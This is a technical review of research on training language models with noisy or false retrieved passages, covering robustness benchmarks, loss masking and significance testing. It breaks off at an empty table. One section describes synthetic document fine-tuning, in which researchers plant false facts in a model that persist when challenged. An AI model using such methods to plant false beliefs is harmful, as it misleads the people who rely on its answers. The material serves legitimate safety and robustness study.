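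The next table shows the smaller model's success rate on delivery tasks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| No noise | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Noise in some attempts, increasing | 22.25% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some attempts, constant difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75% | 13.25% |

Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even on noisy tasks, probably because the agent succeeded too rarely to learn much. Keeping some attempts clean mattered far more than increasing the noise gradually.

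Chen and colleagues suggest that noise improved clean performance by making the training tasks harder. The noise-trained agents also wrote more, which may account for some of the gain. On clean retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter agent trained with noise produced about twice as much text as the one trained without it.

*SOAR* (2026) reports a less favourable result for search agents. When training included contradictory search results, two existing agents, Search-R1 and IKEA, lost an average of 3.8 points. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.1 to 18.2 percent. The paper's own method, which accounts for the source of information when assigning credit for an answer, lost 1.9 points.

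The choice of questions probably contributed to these losses. The false results accompanied questions the model could answer from memory, so ignoring the search results was a good way to earn a reward.

Training can also teach this habit by accident. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that when a document collection lacks the evidence for a question, an agent may earn a reward by guessing from memory. The choice of search environment affected final performance more than the credit-assignment method or the training procedure. Before adding noise on purpose, developers should therefore check that the collection contains the evidence the agent needs.

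### Does the recipe matter less for stronger models?

In February 2025, Ding and colleagues argued that stronger models have little need for special training against noise. They compared several ways to choose training passages, including Yoran and colleagues' mixture, and two special training losses, Fang and colleagues' RAAT and invariant risk minimization (IRM). IRM penalises a model if its loss varies between kinds of passage. Every test used the top five results of an ordinary Wikipedia search.

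On Natural Questions, they report that the relative gap between the best and worst recipes shrank from 21.87 percent for Llama 2 7B to 7.90 percent for Llama 3 8B. For Llama 3, the best recipe scored 44.38 in exact match and the worst 41.13, a difference of about 3 points.

The 7.90 percent gap excludes an even worse recipe, which used only questions with a gold passage available and scored 35.19. Excluding the same recipe for Llama 2 gives a gap of 17.6 percent, not 21.87. Including it for both models gives gaps of 33 percent for Llama 2 and 26 percent for the stronger model. Either way, the gap is smaller for the stronger model, but the difference is less than the published drop from 21.87 to 7.90 percent.

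Averages over all four benchmarks weaken the argument further. The table shows exact match for five ways to choose the training passage.

| Training passage | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| Random result from the same search | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 40.74 | 47.82 |
| Gold passage where available | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| Result from another question's search | 39.82 | 45.87 |

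The gap between the best and worst choices grew from 2.3 points for Llama 2 to 3.3 for Llama 3. The narrowing that Ding and colleagues report for the overall average depends on IRM's score of 46.72 with Llama 2. That score is questionable because on WebQuestions, one of the four benchmarks, IRM scored exactly 53.96 with both models, while every other recipe scored at least 7 points higher with Llama 3 than with Llama 2.

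Llama 3 8B scored 2.3 points higher when trained with random passages than with gold ones. But each random passage was chosen from the search results for its question, so it may well contain the answer. These passages also resemble the test conditions more closely than gold passages do, so the result doesn't show how well the model uses gold passages after training.

Ding and colleagues found that training only on irrelevant passages did almost no harm compared with training on gold ones. This is surprising because the same kind of training badly damaged Llama 3 8B's use of gold passages in Schumacher and colleagues' experiment. Ding and colleagues used a very low learning rate of 0.000001, which may have preserved more of the model's existing reading ability.

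They also compared gold and random training passages across a wide range of model sizes. These are the exact match scores on Natural Questions.

| Model | Gold passages | Random results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35.3 | 36.1 |
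| Llama 3 70B | 44.8 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.9 | 40.0 |

Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with gold passages, while most larger models, except Llama 3 70B, did better with random ones. On HotpotQA, the difference was already negligible at 3 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues suggest that small models benefit more from training passages that contain the answer, while larger models can learn from less reliable text.

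The newer model's confidence was also a better guide to whether its answers were correct. On HotpotQA before fine-tuning, Llama 2's average confidence was 93.8 percent for correct answers and 95.8 percent for wrong ones, while Llama 3's was 97.5 and 91.3 percent. A more reliable confidence score could help determine when a model should override a passage. Fine-tuning on random results still widened Llama 3's gap between correct and wrong answers, from 6.2 to 12.8 points.

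### How robust are newer models without special training?

Tests with ordinary search results are encouraging. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 retrieved passages. One of its three measures is the no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer without them. All the models scored above 80 percent on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90 percent.

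The no-degradation rate can overstate a model's robustness. If a model answers a question wrongly without passages, it can't do any worse with them, so the question always counts as a success. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly without passages and has a no-degradation rate of 85 percent. The passages have then spoiled 15 of every 50 correct answers, or 30 percent. Larger models can also appear less robust because they answer more questions correctly without passages, which leaves more answers to spoil. Cao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B was more robust than the 70-billion-parameter version, even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

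Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changed the style, format or sentence order of passages but kept the facts. Some answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which can leave the average almost unchanged. Equal clean accuracy before and after noisy training therefore doesn't mean the model still gets the same questions right.

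Deliberately distracting text is much harder to handle. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines 11 datasets covering search-based questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The hard distractors are texts a language model wrote to fit each question without helping to answer it.

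| Model | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |

These figures are harmonic means, which fall sharply if a model does badly on even one dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average still falls a lot with hard distractors, from 80.2 to 57.0. The effect varied greatly between tasks. On MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, Gemini scored 87.3 percent with no distractor, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a hard distractor. On competition mathematics, hard distractors lowered its score only from 87.7 to 83.2 percent.

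When a distractor was more similar to the question, the models tended to reason for longer but still answer less accurately. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found a related problem in models that handle images. Versions trained to reason generally mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built on, and more often in their wrong answers.

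Newer models had similar weaknesses. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put incorrect draft solutions in the prompts of models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that performance dropped consistently and significantly. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added related but unhelpful evidence to search agents' results, which lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 points. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points while Tongyi DeepResearch lost 17.3, although they scored similarly without the added evidence. Tongyi opened at least one of the added documents on 74 of 100 sampled questions, and Gemini on only 2.

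Training can still reduce such errors, but the result depends on the method. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a dataset of questions with and without distractors, and also used reinforcement learning to train them on the same dataset. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, while another also rewarded picking out the helpful information in the prompt. The table shows average scores with hard distractors.

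| Model | No extra training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases existing abilities. The distractors may have contributed little, because fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's answers can lower its performance even without them. Training on the same questions without distractors would have separated the two effects.

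Reinforcement learning helped all three models, though the largest gained only 2.8 points even with the extra reward. The paper concludes that this method improves performance on clean inputs too, but its main table of training results covers only prompts with distractors.

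## Can false passages in training leave false beliefs in the model?

A model trained on a passage that falsely places "Time" on *Wish You Were Here* might later name that album when the prompt contains no passage. A test with gold passages would miss this harm, because the passage would supply the right answer.

The risk depends mainly on which words the model is trained to produce. The usual method pairs a false passage with a true target answer, so training never rewards the false statement. Training on the full text of false documents does reward it, and can implant false beliefs that the model maintains when challenged directly, though the experiments showing this used thousands of documents per fact.

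### Which tokens count towards the loss

A language model predicts every token of a training example, but the developer chooses which predictions count. For an example with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})
$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. Setting $m_t$ to 0 is called loss masking. The table shows three ways to train on one false passage, with the tokens that count in bold.

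| Method | Passage | Question | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only loss, true target | "Time" is on *Wish You Were Here*. | Which album features "Time"? | **The Dark Side of the Moon** |
| Loss on the whole text | **"Time" is on *Wish You Were Here*.** | **Which album features "Time"?** | **The Dark Side of the Moon** |
| Answer-only loss, copied target | "Time" is on *Wish You Were Here*. | Which album features "Time"? | **Wish You Were Here** |

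If the loss covers only the answer and the target is true, the model learns to produce only the correct album title. If anything, this should strengthen its knowledge of the true fact.

When the loss covers the whole text, as in pretraining, the model also learns to continue '"Time" is on' with the wrong title. Nothing earlier in the text supplies that title, so the model can predict it only by storing the falsehood in its weights. The same example then trains the model to give the true answer. Augenstein calls the result of such contradictory training data intra-memory conflict. It can make a model's answers uncertain and unstable even if the falsehood never fully replaces the truth.

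Developers teach a model to follow its passages by training it on answers copied from them. When the passage is false, this directly trains the model to give the false answer. But the passage is in the prompt, so the model can learn to copy the answer without storing it.

Masked tokens still influence the weights. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that later tokens can attend to the masked ones, so training changes how the model represents them. These changes only help the model predict the tokens included in the loss. In the Pink Floyd example, the model could learn to recognise the passage as wrong.

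Their main experiment used toxic text instead of false text. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B on 4 billion tokens, about 5 percent of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training on these documents made the model write significantly more toxic text than any other method they tried. Masking the toxic sentences avoided this, and the model trained with masking was also better at recognising toxic comments.

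However, masking a few words may not be enough. In a second experiment, the models avoided producing the names of invented entities but still learned facts about them from the rest of the documents. A developer who wants to keep a falsehood out of the weights should therefore mask the whole passage, not just the wrong answer.

*Surprise Masking* (2026), which uses masking to protect private data, cautions that masking offers no formal guarantee, because the masked tokens remain visible as context. The best evidence for masking comes from an experiment in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which compared two models trained on text containing a special marker token. The models were identical except that one never learned to produce the marker. That model behaved much more safely, but the paper says the reason is poorly understood.

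### True answers that the model doesn't know

A true target can also do damage if the model doesn't already know the answer and the passage doesn't contain it, because the example then teaches the model to state a fact that is new to it.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (May 2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know, without any passages. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question in 10 prompts with different worked examples and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

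The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Training worked best when it stopped after 5 to 10 passes over the data, before the model had learned most of the unknown facts. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the unknown facts had done serious harm. The table shows exact match for models that trained on only one kind of fact.

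| Training facts | All test questions: early stop | 50 passes | Well-known facts: early stop | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

"Well-known facts" are test questions that the original model consistently answered correctly. After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of them wrong, although none of them appeared in its training data.

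Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to these effects:

$$
\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}
$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If the model learns all the examples, replacing a tenth of the known facts with unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points.

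All these facts were true. The team considered using invented ones but worried that they might behave differently. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can disturb existing knowledge, not that it implants falsehoods. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts, which is one possible reason for the disturbance.

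Noisy-context training probably causes less of this damage because it is usually short, with only one or two passes over the data in Schumacher's and Tu's experiments. The number of passes is a rough guide, since raising the learning rate can have a similar effect to adding passes. Yoran and colleagues' question filter and the targets in knowledge-aware fine-tuning guard against the damage more directly.

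### Training on whole false documents

Some safety researchers implant false facts in models, for example to see how a model behaves when it holds a particular belief. In their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. The researchers then train another model on the full text of these documents. "Belief" here means only that the model acts as if the claim were true.

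In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

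Most of the implanted facts carried over to such tasks. They also persisted when the researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and when a second model argued against them over four turns. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were more fragile. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

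Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the false facts at least as much as smaller ones did. Giving Qwen3-32B more time to reason made almost no difference to how much it believed them.

Training on documents about one false fact can also make a model worse at telling real entities from fictional ones, even when its scores on standard ability tests hardly change. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* by asking models whether 24 real and 24 fictional entities were real.

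Slocum and colleagues found weaker belief, though, when they cut the number of synthetic documents from 40,000 to 8,000. These experiments compute the loss on the whole text and repeat each falsehood many times. In noisy-context training, a given falsehood typically appears in a handful of passages, and the loss usually excludes them. The experiments therefore don't show that a few false passages would have the same effect.

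### Does it help to mark the documents as false?

Labelling training documents as false did little to stop the model from believing plausible claims in them. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the specific false statements. Both notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the model readily identified them as false, but it didn't seem to apply that ability while learning from them.

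Telling the model to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained the model on chats, each with a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) that stated the false facts and told the model to act as if they were true. When they tested the model without the system prompt, it no longer believed the false facts. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the belief but did not fully prevent it.

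Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats trained a separate role-playing behavior. A simpler explanation is that the prompt already supplied the false facts, so the model could use them without storing them. If either explanation is right, developers who use copied targets have less reason to worry about leaving false beliefs in the model, since their prompts also supply the false answer.

Sutradhar and Roger's experiment supports this, with an important condition. They put a false fact in the prompt, masked it from the loss, and trained Qwen3-8B on a document that assumed the fact was true. In one example, 45 masked tokens state that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared. The next 187 tokens, which count toward the loss, come from an article written to mourn it.

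With the false fact in the prompt, all three learning rates tested produced the same level of belief within 64 training steps. Without it, belief stayed at the untrained model's level only at the lowest rate, 0.00006. Doubling that rate made the model believe the false facts even without them in the prompt. A model can therefore still learn a masked falsehood if the tokens included in the loss repeat it and the learning rate is too high.

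This training also made the model more likely to accept new false claims. Sutradhar and Roger measured how often it acted on a false fact in the prompt without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts outside the training data, it did so 9 percent of the time before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent after training on 10,000. They wanted this effect, but a developer training a model to follow the passages it is given might not want it.

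### Inconsistent statements in pretraining

Ordinary pretraining text already contains errors and contradictions. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of these in training text in a controlled experiment and found that a little inconsistency can be useful.

Researchers trained small eight-layer models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. In the noisy versions, each detail in the first paragraph about a person, such as a birth date or university, had a 1, 5 or 10 percent chance of being wrong, while the second paragraph about that person stayed correct. The loss covered the whole text, so the models trained on the false details too.

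Models trained on fully consistent documents followed the context whenever it contradicted what they had learned, however confident they were. Models trained on documents with just 1 percent inconsistency followed the context early in training but later relied on memory instead. This fits the earlier rule for choosing between the two sources. If 1 percent of the context is wrong, memory becomes the better source once it is right more than 99 percent of the time.

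However, the models then got worse at reading passages about people they had never seen, where memory could not help. The next table shows their accuracy on such passages at the end of training. The "skewed" column is for training data in which a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as in real text.

| Chance of a wrong detail | Everyone equally common | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
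| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

A moderate share of inconsistency helped only under certain conditions. At 1 percent, and with a skewed distribution, the models relied on memory for common people and on the context for rare ones, while still reading new passages fairly well. They probably kept this reading skill because they had not memorised the rare people's details and still needed the context for them. At 5 or 10 percent, they read new passages much worse, even with the skew. With skew but no inconsistency, they followed the context too readily.

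The experiment provides little evidence about false beliefs, because the wrong details were random and the model had little chance to learn any single falsehood in place of the truth. Training on a popular myth that thousands of web pages repeat would be closer to synthetic document fine-tuning.

Later training can also undo what a model learned in pretraining. When context and memory conflicted, Pythia-6.9B gave the memorised answer 86.8 percent of the time before instruction tuning and 18.3 percent after it. For Olmo-7B, the figure fell from 55.1 to 21.4 percent.

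Kim and colleagues also added noise after pretraining, using 1,000 people, 500 training steps and an answer-only loss. More noise made the models rely more on memory, especially for facts they knew well. The researchers suggest using more noise for systems that search the open web and less for those using curated legal or medical databases. But this comparison measured which source the models preferred, so given the losses in the table, developers who follow the advice should also check how well the model reads passages about unfamiliar facts.

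### A closed-book test for contamination

To detect implanted falsehoods, researchers would take the facts they altered in the training passages and ask about them with no passage, before and after fine-tuning. They should count planted wrong answers as well as correct ones. If $f$ is the share of altered facts for which a model gives the planted answer, then

$$
\text{contamination} = f_{\text{noisy}} - f_{\text{clean}}
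$$

where $f_{\text{noisy}}$ comes from the model trained on false passages and $f_{\text{clean}}$ from the clean-trained baseline. Subtracting the baseline matters because a model might have named *Wish You Were Here* anyway. A drop in correct answers without a rise in planted ones would suggest that training had disturbed the fact without replacing it.

The score before training shows whether the model had a true belief to lose. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that small models almost never gave the correct author of a book when shown a false statement about who wrote it. Many of these models could not name who wrote any of the books even without the false statement, so they had no true belief to lose. The wording of the question also changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory, by as much as 95 points, which is a good reason to test with several wordings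 and use the same ones before and after training.

Exact match could miss a belief that appears only indirectly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, along with open questions whose answers another model grades. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) offers a suitable baseline for training on whole documents. It trains one model on biographies that include 1,000 contradictory pairs, and another on the same data with one biography from each pair removed.

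In Schumacher and colleagues' experiment, models trained on false dates scored within 2 points of the clean-trained ones when tested without a passage, which is some evidence against general damage to memory. But the test questions were not the training questions, and few of them asked for a date, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models had absorbed the particular false dates in their training passages. Sutradhar and Roger's test without the false fact in the prompt comes closer to measuring this, although they trained on documents instead of question-answer pairs.

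Evidence that clean training can repair the harm has the same gap. In *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2024) trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters to give false answers to general-knowledge questions, with no passage to copy from. Further training on clean data largely restored the models' accuracy. But the researchers measured that accuracy on a separate set of questions, and their test for leftover noise covered reversed and transliterated text, not false facts. The models may have stopped giving false answers in general while still holding some of the specific falsehoods they learned.

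## Do the published comparisons show that clean accuracy is unharmed?

Most experiments with noisy training data found little or no loss of clean accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a real loss can go unnoticed if the test has too few questions or the baseline is poor.

The false-date experiment rules out a large loss on gold passages, but not a loss of one or two points. Training on a mixture of passages may have lowered accuracy by about a point. With RbFT, the loss on ordinary search results could be from zero to almost 4 points. Neither study specified beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable.

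### What a fair comparison needs

Almost any training looks good when the baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, Llama 3 8B averaged 34.8 percent exact match before fine-tuning. Training on random search results raised that average by 13.5 points, but the result was only 2.3 points higher than with gold training.

For Llama 2 7B, gold training alone raised the score from 2.2 to 39.3 percent. Much of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, since the original model's F1 was already 14.1. Yet the paper cites a similar rise on one benchmark, also after gold training, as a sign of greater resistance to noisy documents.

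Fine-tuning itself can also lower accuracy in a way that looks like an effect of noise. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), fine-tuning on text with random character errors cut a model's accuracy to nearly zero, but using a tenth of the learning rate preserved it. The paper's main comparison for language models is fairer because the baseline is trained identically on clean inputs. The noise-trained models' clean accuracy stays within a point of that baseline's.

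Both models should train for the same number of steps, and the paper should state how many gold examples each one saw. Suppose a developer has 10,000 gold examples and replaces half of them with irrelevant ones. If accuracy on gold passages falls, the cause could be the irrelevant examples or the 5,000 missing gold ones. A second baseline trained for the same number of steps on only 5,000 gold examples would separate the two effects.

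Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three LoRA runs on a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any change to the data or recipe produced. The paper estimates that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 runs of each setup being compared. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports standard deviations of about 3.5 points across five seeds on two language-understanding tests. Scores on simple question answering may vary much less, but checking this takes more than one run.

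The models also need the same generation and scoring settings. Schumacher and colleagues tuned settings such as the sampling temperature for each model, so part of a one-point difference could come from the settings. Scoring can matter even more. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised a model's reported GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 percent by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from its output.

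A finding of no harm applies only to the amount of noise tested. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports that a small 10-layer model had 99.7 percent clean accuracy after fine-tuning at a corruption rate of 50 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for the baseline. Clean accuracy fell to 92.2 percent at a corruption rate of 70 percent and to 60.0 percent at a rate of 90 percent.

The next table applies these requirements to the two studies.

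| Requirement | False dates | RbFT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained baseline | Yes | Nearly, but its detection task included defective passages |
| Equal training steps | Yes for false dates, unknown for the mixture | Yes |
| Number of gold examples stated | Not for the mixture | No |
| Several seeds | None reported | None reported |
| Meaning of "clean" | Gold passages written by GPT-3.5 | Top five search results |
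| Acceptable loss fixed beforehand | No | No |

### How to show that a loss is small enough

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the results would be if two models were equally accurate. If the results wouldn't be surprising, the models may still differ. With ContextTQE's 75 test questions and 84 percent accuracy, two independent scores would have to differ by about 12 points to be significantly different.

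Medical researchers have the same problem when a new treatment is simpler than the old one and only needs to work about as well. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of a simpler surgical procedure. Researchers can use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the new treatment is unacceptably worse unless there is evidence that it isn't.

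Let $\Delta$ be the noise-trained model's accuracy minus that of the clean-trained baseline, and let $m$ be the margin, the largest acceptable loss. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this kind of test for prediction models. Its two hypotheses are

$$
H_0: \Delta \le -m \qquad\qquad H_1: \Delta > -m
$$

Researchers measure $\Delta$ and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that would contain the true difference in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. The new treatment passes only if the whole interval lies above the limit set by the margin (Cuzick and Sasieni, *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, 2022). These invented results show possible outcomes with a margin of 2 points.

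| Measured change | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 to +0.5 | Any loss is acceptably small |
| −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | The loss is real but acceptable |
| −0.5 | −3.0 to +2.0 | The test is too small to tell |
| −3.5 | −4.5 to −2.5 | The loss is unacceptable |

Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one that the results satisfy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets it at 2 points, based on how precisely a test with 2,000 items can measure accuracy, and recommends a smaller margin when errors are costly.

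For noisy training, the search system's error rate offers a more practical basis. Suppose a share $q$ of passages are irrelevant, the rest are gold, and training raises accuracy on the irrelevant ones by $G$ points. Overall accuracy then doesn't fall as long as the loss on gold passages is at most

$$
m = \frac{qG}{1-q}
$$

If 5 percent of passages are irrelevant and the gain on them is 20 points, the margin is about 1.1 points.

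Few researchers seem to set a margin. Singh audited 16 claims that compressing a model, for example by storing its weights less precisely, left its quality essentially unchanged. None of the claims had a margin stated in advance.

### Which of the false-date changes exceed chance?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the uncertainty in a comparison. If two models each score about $p$ on $n$ questions, and the scores are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference is roughly

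$$
\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

With 80 percent accuracy and the false-date study's 7,500 test questions, this gives ±1.3 points. The table shows how accuracy on gold passages changed compared with the clean-trained baseline.

| Model | False dates: change | 95% interval | Mixture: change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −0.7 | −2.0 to +0.6 | −1.1 | −2.4 to +0.2 |
| Gemma-7B | +1.5 | +0.2 to +2.8 | −2.5 | −3.8 to −1.2 |
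| Llama-3-8B | −0.8 | −2.1 to +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.3 to +0.3 |

Only Gemma's two changes exceed 1.3 points, and both depend on its clean-trained score of 81.5 percent, which may be a copying error. Gemma's scores after training on the mixture also appear to be rounded to whole points, so the loss of 2.5 points could be anywhere from 2 to 3.

With a 2-point margin, Gemma would pass after training on false dates, Mistral would be borderline and Llama would narrowly fail. No model would pass after training on the mixture. This is only an illustration, because the margin was chosen after the results were known.

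The mixture lowered all three scores, which is stronger evidence of a loss than any one result. Mistral and Llama lost an average of about 1.05 points. If their results are independent, the interval for that average is ±0.9, so chance in the choice of test questions probably doesn't fully explain the loss.

But these intervals don't include variation between training runs. If repeat runs varied with a standard deviation of just half a point, the interval would widen from ±1.3 to ±1.9 for a single model and from ±0.9 to ±1.3 for the average. Gemma's gain and the average loss could then both be due to chance.

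Related questions can widen the intervals further. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Several questions in the false-date study may come from the same newspaper paragraph, but each has its own GPT-3.5 passage, which probably makes the effect smaller.

### Why results for each question would be sharper

The calculation above treats the scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison uses this fact by looking only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If these make up a share $d$ of the test and the overall difference is small, the interval is about

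$$
\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}
$$

Training on false dates lowered Llama's score from 80.7 to 79.9 percent, a net loss of 60 correct answers. The published averages don't show whether this drop could be due to chance, because that depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If Llama lost 210 correct answers and gained 150, the interval around the 0.8-point drop would be ±0.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it lost 630 and gained 570, the interval would be ±0.9 points, and the drop could be due to chance.

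In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is often about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. For the false-date study, this rule gives an interval of ±0.9 points. Mistral and Llama lost more than that after training on the mixture, but not after training on false dates. Two versions of the same model probably agree more often than most pairs, which would narrow the interval further.

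Singh also calculates how many questions a test needs. For an 80 percent chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the number is

$$
n = \left(\frac{2.49\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2
$$

This formula suits tests that detect only losses. Singh applies it to tests for a difference in either direction, where the chance of passing is closer to 60 percent.

Across 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, the median disagreement was 12 percent. At that rate, a test needs 1,855 questions for a 2-point margin and 7,420 for a 1-point margin. The false-date study's 7,500 questions could therefore have been just enough to test for a 1-point loss if the researchers had compared the answers question by question. Shen and colleagues' datasets have 200 questions each, so the smallest practical margin for each would be about 6 points.

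### How large could RbFT's loss be?

Tu and colleagues tested their models on 3,000 questions. The models scored close to 50 percent, so the interval for a difference between two scores, treated as independent, is about ±2.5 points. Llama scored 48.4 percent after RbFT and 49.7 percent after the version whose answering examples used unaltered search results, a difference of −1.3 points (interval −3.8 to +1.2). For Qwen, the difference was −0.1 points (interval −2.6 to +2.4). Neither result shows a clear loss or rules out one of more than 2 points.

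Tu and colleagues used paired tests elsewhere in the paper and could have run one here for a sharper comparison. Their ablation marks significance only where another version did worse than RbFT, so readers can't tell whether 49.7 is significantly better than 48.4. If the two versions disagreed on 12 percent of questions, the confidence interval would be ±1.2 points, just smaller than the 1.3-point loss. If they disagreed on 20 percent, the interval would be ±1.6 points and the loss could be due to chance.

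### Equal averages can hide changed answers

Even a well-measured average can miss changes that matter to users. In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight models on questions with and without 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of them. They asked each question 20 times in each condition to estimate how often the model answered correctly. If $\Delta_i$ is the change on question $i$, their measure of instability over $N$ questions is

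$$
\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|
$$

Gains and losses don't cancel out in this average as they would in an ordinary one, so chance alone would make it greater than zero. The researchers estimated that effect from the answers without added words and subtracted it. The table shows results in percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The last column is the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops.

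| Model | Accuracy without added words | Average change | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
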